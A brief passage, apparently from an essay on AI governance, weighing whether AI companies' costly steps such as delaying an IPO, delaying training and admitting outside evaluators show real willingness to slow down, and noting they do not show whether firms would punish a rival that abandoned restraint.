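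Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of willingness to slow down than endorsements. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and Anthropic delayed its own training. Letting in outside evaluators is even better evidence, because it makes later cheating easier to discover. But none of these steps was a response to a rival's restraint or breach, so they don't show whether the companies would punish a developer that abandoned restraint.
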